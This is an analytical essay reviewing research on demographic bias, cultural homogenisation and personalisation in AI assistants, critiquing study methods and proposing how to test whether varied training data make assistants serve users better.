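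The older findings may apply only to the cues and topics they tested. Poole-Dayan and colleagues showed that Claude 3 Opus did badly when given certain user biographies. Few users would write such a biography before a science question, though an assistant might build up a similar description in its memory. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found little difference when users stated their identity, but they didn't test names or dialects. Pawar and colleagues showed that names affect suggestions about food and clothing, but this doesn't mean that names affect medical advice.

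The gap between two groups also depends on how often their members give each cue. Suppose that writing in a dialect lowers the share of good answers by 10 percentage points, that names have no effect, and that a group writes a tenth of its messages in the dialect. A test that changes only the dialect would find a gap of 10 points, and one that changes only names would find none. The group would lose 1 point on average, though a person who always writes in the dialect would lose the full 10. Neither of the January papers measured how often real users give these cues.

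The same problem affects tests of whether more varied training data helped. If a developer adds text by speakers of a dialect but tests the assistant only with names, they could miss a real improvement. If they test only with stated identities, better scores might come from safety training that taught the model to be careful with words for race, rather than from the new data. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each one, and checking what else each cue changes in the prompt.

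## Evidence from real conversations and real users

Even careful counterfactual tests use imaginary users, and researchers often choose the questions too. Companies that run assistants can start from real users' questions, as OpenAI did for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the assistant. Much of the earlier research looked at people whom institutions use algorithms to judge, such as loan applicants.

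### The same requests under different names

The researchers took millions of real ChatGPT requests and had six OpenAI models answer them for users with different names. The names suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, White, Asian or Hispanic person, and the requests covered 66 tasks in nine domains. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same request, without being shown which name each was for, and classified whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Because GPT-4o compared the answers, the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

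OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports harmful stereotypes in only around 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% in some domains for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were highest for open-ended requests with long answers, especially "Write a story".

ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats. If the 0.1% rate applied to all of those, about 15 in every 100,000 chats would be affected. Few users would notice, but a service with 100 million chats a day would produce 15,000 cases daily.

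The result for gender is more reliable than the results for race. To check GPT-4o's judgments, human raters judged a set of public chats. Their agreement with the model was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, which could mean that there were fewer or that it missed more of them.

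Other differences are harder to classify as harmful. Users with female-associated names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often, and their stories more often had female protagonists. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome these differences and others might not. The study found no difference in overall quality, including accuracy, between names.

The researchers also found that models produced fewer harmful stereotypes after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards an assistant for high-scoring answers, than before it. Both versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the improvement came from post-training and not from more varied text. The improvement may not extend to other cues such as dialect, where Hofmann and colleagues found no such benefit from human feedback.

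### What a change of name misses

OpenAI's study used real requests but varied the names attached to them, so a request written by a man could be tested with a woman's name. Because the request itself stayed the same, the test can't detect a disadvantage that comes from what people ask or how they write. For example, someone who gets a poor answer because they wrote in Amharic would get the same poor answer under any name.

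The study covered mainly English chats, common American names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Names are also a weak cue, since models seldom infer a user's race from one. "Equal quality" here means only that changing the name made no difference to the answer, not that the assistant serves all groups equally well.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had added the method to its standard evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports a later result. The test now has more than 600 difficult prompts and compares only male and female names. In each conversation, the user first gives a name and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. GPT-5.4 Thinking performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, or slightly better.

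OpenAI divides the result on these prompts by 10 to get the reported score, because it chose prompts that are about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. But it chose them because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, an older model. A newer model may have weaknesses that these prompts would not reveal, and the factor of 10 may not be right for it. The card includes no result for race, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

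### Indian and American writers

Experiments can show what real people do with an assistant's help. *Fluent but Foreign* took its writing tasks from an earlier experiment that also included Americans. The tasks were three essays about personal favourites, such as a festival, and an email to a boss.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) describe that experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person did all four tasks in English. About half wrote without AI suggestions, and the others saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key.

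| Participants | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| American | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

Both groups saved time, and the difference between their savings was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that efficiency gains were greater for Americans.

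The claim is based on a different measure, which divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, so Indians tend to score lower automatically. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, even if the suggestions saved neither of them any time.

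Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. They tested this difference on 100 random resamples of each group's data, as if each resample were new evidence. The resamples varied by 4 to 5 points, so the 4.1-point gap could easily be chance.

### How Indian writing changed

The evidence that the suggestions changed people's style is better. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared essays on the same topic by cosine similarity:

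similarity(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. Essays also became more alike within each country.

To find out which group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. With AI, Indian essays moved towards American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays moved towards Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests overstate their certainty by treating thousands of pairs of essays by a few dozen people as independent. Indians also used more AI text (53% of an essay, compared with 42% for Americans), which may explain part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier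 use as part of the finding, since it would also happen outside the experiment.

The emails to a boss show most clearly how AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. A simple program could tell the two groups' emails apart 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they had them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time. The emails didn't mention festivals or foods that could reveal the writer's country, so the program must have relied on style.

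The essays also lost detail. One Indian participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while an essay written with AI mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". The evidence that people chose different subjects is weaker. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas hardly rose, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36.

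### Later experiments

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 people in India and the United States. Among participants who wrote under roughly the original conditions, AI text made up 51% of Indian essays and 22% of American ones. Indians therefore again relied more on the suggestions. Their figure is almost the same as in the original experiment, while the American figure is about half what it was. The researchers did not report time saved or retest whether Indian writing became more American.

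The study mainly tested whether a warning would help. Some participants saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. In the most successful of three versions, the share of AI text fell from 36% to 24%, and people's essays became less alike. In the other two versions, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant, and the essays were on average more alike than those of people who saw no chart.

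*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, September 2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who wrote in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to a boss: one alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. When people wrote alone, the Japanese emails had significantly more of these markers than the American ones.

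| Participants | Change with direct draft | Change with indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts that clashed with the writer's culture produced by far the larger changes, in both directions. Sakai and colleagues take this to mean that AI has more influence when it is a poor cultural match. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly everything. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If a writer whose own emails score *b* keeps a share *k* of a draft that scores *d*, then roughly

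change = *k*(*d* − *b*)

With *k* = 0.9, a writer's score of 6 would fall by 3.6 with a draft that scores 2, and rise by 0.9 with one that scores 7. The writer moves 90% of the way toward either draft, but the clashing draft causes the bigger change because it starts further from the writer's style.

The statistical model supports this reading. For each extra marker in a person's unaided email, the change between their unaided and assisted emails was 0.93 lower, so only about 7% of the differences between people's own styles remained with assistance. Part of that loss is probably noise, because each email was about a different situation, but the result still suggests that individual style disappears along with national style.

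Real assistants may cause less disruption than these drafts did. The researchers chose the most and least indirect drafts from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to maximize the contrast. All three models wrote more indirectly when the prompt was in Japanese, so a Japanese user who asks in Japanese already gets some adaptation. The analysis also left out the 36% of Americans and 3% of Japanese participants who didn't request both drafts. No boss received any of the emails, so we don't know whether the change of style would have caused offence.

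### What users ask for

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) presents a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Respondents most often said they would use AI more for creative writing, translation and writing messages if it had better cultural awareness. They also mentioned local information, practical guidance, legal and government matters, and health.

One respondent asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether the number 11 tram was having problems, but couldn't get an answer. The same person found that assistants understood English questions about a Toronto subway line, even when the questions used its nicknames. A user in Egypt asked in English what a wedding costs on average and got figures unrelated to local prices.

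Among respondents whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% said they switched languages when using AI, mostly to English and mainly because they expected better answers. Of all respondents, 63% said an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once.

These percentages don't generalize to all AI users. Cohere recruited respondents through social media and research communities, half of them worked in technology, and 85% used AI at least daily. People annoyed by AI's cultural mistakes were probably more likely to respond. Even in a random sample of 81, a result of 63% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. This sample also averages fewer than four people per country.

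Some of the survey's wording also biases the results. The question about tasks assumed that a lack of cultural awareness was holding people back. Cohere reports that 67% had "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The survey is most useful as a list of failures to test for, such as the tram and the wedding.

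### What ChatGPT remembers about people

An assistant that adapted to users' backgrounds would need to know something about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 people to see what ChatGPT stores about its users. The participants, nearly all in the United States and Europe, had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

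Users had asked for only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT had stored the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some phrased differently. But even if they missed as many as they found, more than 90% of the memories would still be unrequested. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to store information without a request when it may be useful later, and users can review and delete it.

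About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. The law's "special categories", which include health, religion and ethnic origin, appeared in 7% of memories, and 35% of participants had health information stored. OpenAI's policy is not to store such sensitive facts unless the user asks. However, GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human labels on personal data only 74% of the time on average, so the 7% figure could be quite inaccurate.

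Most memories were accurate. GPT-4o compared each memory's meaning with the user's messages and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but this figure is less reliable because it measures how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history. Common words such as "user" and "is" can match by accident, and the history also included earlier memories.

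The memories are more about people's goals than their origins. About half contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a wish, preference or aim. Such details are a better basis for personalisation than a guess from someone's name. An assistant that knows a user wants more energy and cheap meals can suggest a suitable recipe without assuming anything about the user's nationality.

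Personalisation conflicts with privacy when someone's background matters to the answer. To choose the right words for a condolence note, an assistant may need to know that the family is Buddhist, but OpenAI's rules bar ChatGPT from saving that kind of fact on its own initiative. An assistant that follows the rules has to ask again in each new chat unless the user tells it to remember. Breaking them risks storing a sensitive fact and later using it where it doesn't belong, an error that models often made in tests of remembered preferences. The study looked only at what ChatGPT stored, so it doesn't show whether the memories improved the answers users got.

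### What each method can detect

An assistant might give Filipino nurses worse advice about employment contracts than it gives American nurses. OpenAI's method, which compares answers to the same question with different names attached, would find this only if the nurses' names caused it. If the cause was their phrasing or the assistant's limited knowledge of Philippine labour law, the answers would be equally bad under every name. Records of real conversations contain the nurses' questions but seldom show who asked them.

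An experiment could recruit both groups and have experts grade the advice, but it would need many people. With 86 people in each group, as in the Japanese and American study, and one answer per person, researchers could reliably detect a drop in good answers from 80% to about 61%. They would usually miss a drop to 75%, even though it would matter a great deal to a profession with millions of members.

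Researchers could survey the nurses directly, and some would describe problems that the researchers hadn't thought of. But people can report only the mistakes they notice, and a nurse who doesn't know her rights may be satisfied with wrong advice about them. The same limit applies to the much larger five-country survey of preferences, since no participant had to act on the answers they chose.

None of these studies changed the variety of a model's training data. OpenAI came closest by comparing results before and after reinforcement learning, a stage that follows the initial training on text. The writing experiments changed whether people had AI help or what kind of draft they saw.

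Donated chats come closest to combining real use with information about the user. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT's memories using conversations donated by 80 people, who also gave their age, gender and country. The researchers did not grade the answers that people from different countries received.

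## What a convincing study of inclusive, personalised behaviour would need

The training experiments left out real users, and the studies of real users left the training data alone. A study that joined the two could test the claim about varied data, which breaks down into three statements:

1. Varied training data make an assistant serve its users better.
2. The change leaves no group of users worse off.
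3. When the assistant adapts an answer, the answer fits the person and not only the person's group.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For instance, an assistant might improve for everybody in Bolivia and still treat all Bolivians alike.

### Two models that differ only in their data

To show that varied data cause better service, a developer has to train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, with the same post-training, and change only the mix of text. Adding some text then means removing other text, and the developer should report what they removed, because replacing computer code with text by Angolan authors is a different experiment from replacing American news with it. The developer should also vary only one thing at a time, whether languages, places, topics, authors or raters.

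A convincing study would need to train several models on each data mix, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different assistants. The starting values and the order of the text are random. Suppose this randomness changes user satisfaction by a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point per run. The difference between two single models then has a random error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points, however many people rate them. With four runs for each mix, the error falls to 0.7 points. Few developers could afford eight runs of a leading model, so most studies will have to use smaller models, and their results may not hold for larger ones.

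If the two pretrained models receive identical post-training with few cultural prompts, that post-training could erase a real difference between them. A developer who suspects this could train four kinds of model, combining each of two pretraining mixes with each of two post-training mixes.

### The measures and an invented example

Let *S*(*g*, *d*) be the share of requests for which users in group *g* say that the answer met their need, when the model was trained on data mix *d*. The ordinary mix is 0 and the varied mix is 1. Then

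Change for group *g* = *S*(*g*, 1) − *S*(*g*, 0)

Effect of the data = average of these changes over all groups

Quality gap = highest *S*(*g*, *d*) − lowest *S*(*g*, *d*)

To measure fit, the varied model answers each request with the user's own profile, with no profile, and with the profile of a stranger from the same group:

Gain from a profile = *S*(own) − *S*(none)

Personal fit = *S*(own) − *S*(stranger)

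A model fits its users only if both figures are positive in every group. This criterion tests steerable pluralism (the ability to adapt to a given person), not whether the model reproduces a population's spread of opinion.

Suppose a developer adds Spanish text from many countries and tests the result in three of them. The table gives invented percentages of satisfied users.

| Users in | Ordinary data, no profile | Varied data, no profile | Varied data, stranger's profile | Varied data, own profile |
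|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 80 | 85 | 86 | 91 |
| Spain | 82 | 86 | 87 | 90 |
| Bolivia | 75 | 72 | 76 | 74 |
| Average | 79 | 81 | 83 | 85 |

On average, the model trained on varied data passes every test. The varied data raise satisfaction by 2 points, and giving the model each user's own profile raises it by another 4. Satisfaction is also 2 points higher with the user's own profile than with a stranger's.

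In Bolivia, satisfaction falls by 3 points, and the quality gap doubles from 7 to 14. Perhaps most of the new text was Mexican and shifted the default answer towards Mexico. Using Bolivians' own profiles adds 2 points, but using a Bolivian stranger's profile adds 4, so knowing the country helped and the details about the individual made the answers worse. A study that didn't test a stranger's profile would have reported successful personalisation in Bolivia.

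This average counts each country equally. If the developer weighted the countries by population instead, the measured effect of the data would rise from 2 points to about 4, because Bolivia would have little weight.

Real results can shift in the same way. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, tested seven assistants on 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI service. A trained model, standing in for the users, compared answers written with and without a short user profile. It preferred the answers written with a profile 45.2% of the time overall, but 49.9% when groups defined by how people give feedback counted equally. A single average would not have shown that the rate was 62.8% for people who often give feedback, 38.1% for those who seldom do, and 40.2% for rural users.

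### Why the stranger should come from the same group

Suppose a profile describes a 34-year-old Bolivian nurse who dislikes small talk and is studying for an exam. If the assistant reacts only to "Bolivian" and "34", it would give her the same answer when using the profile of another Bolivian her age, so neither profile would do better. Her own profile can do consistently better only if the assistant makes good use of something particular to her. A Norwegian's profile would be a poor comparison, because hers could then do better on nationality alone.

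The study still needs to compare these answers with ones given without a profile. A stranger's profile may contain something harmful, such as a diet that the user can't follow, so her own profile could lead to better answers than a stranger's without being better than no profile at all.

Health researchers make a similar distinction between targeted messages, aimed at a segment of the population, and tailored ones. The trial protocol *Targeted versus tailored multimedia patient engagement to enhance depression recognition and treatment* describes announcements targeted by sex and income level. Whether tailored messages appear to work can depend on what they are compared with. In *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages significantly increased activity in all six studies that compared them with no message on the subject, but in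 only one of the six that compared them with a generic message.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of a user's past behaviour, such as headlines the user had written, and measured how well the models predicted what that user wrote or chose next. The user's own records improved the score by 0.041 per token compared with no records. Substituting other users' records on similar subjects reduced the gain to 0.024, and substituting another user's whole profile, without close matching, reduced it to 0.005. How much of the gain appears to be personal therefore depends heavily on how similar the other users' records are. Liu and colleagues matched records by content, not by the users' backgrounds, so their result doesn't separate personalisation from stereotyping.

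*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used a related control in predicting individual raters' judgments, comparing examples from the same rater with examples from other raters. The same rater's examples worked better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more, so a fair test needs profiles with enough information to tell people apart.

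Measuring how far an answer is from a group's stereotype can't replace this comparison. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer World Values Survey questions for 1,000 real respondents. With demographic profiles, five of the models gave answers closer to the respondents' own. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with a profile were closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's real answers were. Another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer to the centre than the person about 50% of the time.

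Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. If a model has only someone's age, education and occupation, its safest guess lies near the middle of that group. When they replaced the profiles with conversations, most of them synthetic, the answers moved away from the group's centre, and GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%. But the answers did not become more like the person's own. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's real answers fell from 0.61 with a profile to 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the topic of the conversation, which was below the 0.58 it had with no information at all.

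### How many people the study needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 80% satisfaction from 77%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

Testing whether new data narrow a three-point gap takes four cells, because each of the two groups has to try both models. The random errors of all four cells add up. At the satisfaction rates before the change:

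*n* = 7.84 × (2 × 0.160 + 2 × 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 5,900 per cell

That makes about 23,500 people in all, which is enough only if the new data close the gap completely. If the data halve the gap, the study needs about 23,500 people in each cell.

These figures assume that each person rates one answer. A study would need fewer people if each person rated both models' answers to the same request. If people are satisfied with one answer but not the other for 15% of requests, the study could detect a three-point change with about 1,300 people per group and test the gap with about 2,600.

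Collecting more ratings per person also reduces the number of people needed, but the benefit is limited because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If the correlation between them (the intraclass correlation) is 0.1, collecting ten ratings from each person would reduce the number of people needed from 2,900 to about 560. More ratings per person could not reduce it below about 290.

If a group makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 290,000 people to include 2,900 of its members, so researchers have to recruit them directly. Overlapping groups are even harder to study, because five languages, three age bands, two sexes and two levels of education make 60 combinations. Covering them all would take roughly 175,000 people for each model if each person gave one rating. A study could instead choose in advance a few combinations where earlier tests found problems, such as people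 of foreign origin with little schooling.

A small sample can easily make a harmful change look safe. With 200 people from a group per model and satisfaction near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the group's change is about 8 points either way, so a study could find no significant fall even if there was a serious one. To show that no group is worse off, the developer should set the largest acceptable fall beforehand and show that the 95% confidence interval excludes anything larger.

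Small samples also exaggerate the quality gap. If the true satisfaction rate were 80% in each of ten groups, and a study sampled 200 people from each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by almost 9 points on average by chance. Researchers can remove much of this noise with statistical models that pull small groups' results towards the overall average. These models may also hide a group that is badly served, so researchers should publish the raw results too.

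### Who should judge

The user is the best judge of whether an answer met their need, but specialists have to check whether it was correct. For a condolence note, the recipient's judgement matters too.

Users shouldn't know which answer used their profile. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, researchers applied painful heat to 102 adults and pretended to relieve it with a machine. People who believed the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology reported more relief than those who believed it worked for people in general.

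Asking people whether an answer felt personal is no better. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) randomly assigned 331 people to AI assistants with different degrees of personalisation. About 90% of those with some personalisation felt the assistant was tailored to them, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic version.

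Neither hired raters nor other AI models can simply take the user's place. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three hired raters compare personalised and generic answers for real users' profiles. The raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. AI judges gave the personalised answers higher scores, and some rewarded the mere mention of a user's interests. But the raters agreed only weakly with one another, and nobody asked the users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research reports, four AI judges predicted real users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

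A specially trained judge can do better. Without a profile, the judge that Hong and colleagues built picked the user's preferred answer in 77% of cases. With a profile, it did so in 82%, close to the 83% that human annotators achieved. A developer could use such a judge to extend a study, after checking the judge's accuracy separately for each group.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from varied raters. Ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with measures of the qualities participants had said they cared about. If an assistant writes shorter answers when it has a user's profile, users may be reacting to the length rather than to the personalisation. A study should therefore report answer length in each condition.

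People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. This could create a false gap between two countries' ratings, but it should largely cancel out when researchers compare the same group's ratings of different models.

### Recording background with consent

To report results by group, researchers need to know which groups each participant belongs to. The safest way to find out is to ask, with an open field, room for several answers and an option to decline. Inferring people's backgrounds from their chats is error-prone. For example, Zhang, Liu and August found that a model had inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French.

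Researchers should tell participants what they will store, for how long, and whether the assistant will see it. Under the GDPR, a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process special categories of data, such as religion. Researchers can store these details separately from the chats and link the two only for analysis. They should also publish how many people in each group declined, since people who decline because they mistrust the company may be the ones it serves worst.

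An answer written for one participant using a stranger's profile could reveal that the stranger has diabetes or is looking for a new job. Researchers would have to remove identifying details first and get separate consent from participants to use their profiles in this way.

A study should test stored memories, names, earlier chats and direct statements separately, because Tonneau et al. and Weeber et al. found that the direction of a bias can change with the cue that reveals a user's background. Dialect differs from these cues because it is part of the request. A user who writes in African American English gives the assistant that cue even without a profile, so a study should not assume that an assistant without a profile has no information about the user's background.

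### Requests where adapting would be wrong

Some requests should get the same answer whoever asks. To build a set of these requests, researchers need specialists to confirm that the user's background is irrelevant. Weeber and colleagues used medical questions for which doctors had checked that the right answer didn't depend on the user's demographic group.

The score should count changes of substance, such as a different dose, and ignore changes of tone. Since a model may vary its answers anyway, researchers also need to ask it the same question twice without a profile:

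Wrong adaptation = share of answers that change when a profile is added − share that change between two runs without one

If profiles change 9% of the answers and repetition alone changes 4%, the score is 5 points. Experts should check accuracy separately, because a model that gives everybody the same wrong dose would have a perfect score.

A study should report results on requests that need no personalisation separately from personal fit. An assistant that never adapts does well on these requests and badly on the others, and an average would hide both facts. The study should also include many of these requests. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, each human rater thought that only about 20% of the user details they saw should affect the answer, while AI models marked 40% to 60% as relevant.

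### The case against sorting users into groups

Some evidence suggests that groups are the wrong unit of analysis. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used age, gender, education, income and political position to predict people's answers to the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between prediction and answer was 0.21, so the five characteristics together explained about 4% of the variation in answers.

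Sorensen inferred written descriptions of raters' values from their judgments, grouped the raters by these descriptions, and found the groups far more predictive than demographic groups of the same size. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found that 100 ratings were enough to predict much of a person's taste in abstract art and portraits, but that the resulting description of their taste revealed almost nothing about their age or gender. Taste in art may not resemble taste in advice, but all three findings support the view that an assistant should learn from what individuals choose, and that group labels add little except stereotypes and a privacy risk.

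Learning what individuals prefer is difficult. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of PRISM participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer added 1.11 points. Participants differed in stable ways, but a median of six conversations each was too few to measure those differences well. Chen and colleagues also describe PRISM-X, a study in which 530 participants returned two years later. Fine-tuning on a person's own preferences was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's.

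A developer can use group labels to check how well an assistant serves people without using them to decide how it responds. Even a label that barely helps predict what one person wants can reveal unequal service. Suppose two equally large groups are 80% and 77% satisfied. Group membership then explains about 0.1% of the variation in satisfaction, yet the second group gets 30,000 more unsatisfactory answers per million requests. Comparing clusters of people with similar tastes might miss this gap, because each cluster could include people from both groups.

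The objection succeeds against assistants that adapt to demographic labels. It also shows a limit of audits, because someone can be badly served without belonging to any group that the researchers recorded. A study should therefore also look for the worst-served individuals, whatever their background. It would have to use half of each person's ratings to identify these individuals and the other half to measure their satisfaction, because someone who is normally satisfied with 80% of answers would still, by chance, dislike at least four out of ten about 12% of the time.

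### What existing studies meet

| Study | Changed only the variety of training data | Reported results by group | Users judged answers to their own requests | Compared own profile with a stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues, labelling experiment | No, added labels to the same items | By region | No | No |
| *Aligned but Flattened* | Partly, left out two countries' answers but also shrank the dataset | For some groups | No | No |
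| Yao and colleagues | No, compared ways of choosing examples | By country | No, native speakers judged set questions | No |
| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* | No, compared whose ratings a model learned from | By group of raters | No | No |
| *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* | No | By name | No, a model judged | No |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Yes | No, a trained model judged | Partly, scrambled the profile shown to the judge |
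| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly, matched by content and not by group |
| Zhang, Liu and August | No | No | No, hired raters judged | No |

None of these studies had users judge answers to their own requests, and none fully met the first or the last criterion. An experiment that met all four would be expensive, but a developer that already trains several small models before each large one could include a change of mix among them. To support a claim that varied data made its assistant inclusive and personal, it should publish at least:

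- what it varied (languages, places, topics, authors or raters), how much it added and what it removed
- a comparison with a model trained on the ordinary mix, with the same size, amount of data and post-training, and the number of training runs for each
- satisfaction and accuracy for every group before and after the change, with sample sizes, margins of error and the quality gap
- users' blind ratings of answers written with their own profile, no profile and a stranger's profile from the same group, separately for each kind of cue
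- the rate of wrong adaptation on requests where background should make no difference
- how it recruited people and recorded their backgrounds, and how many in each group declined
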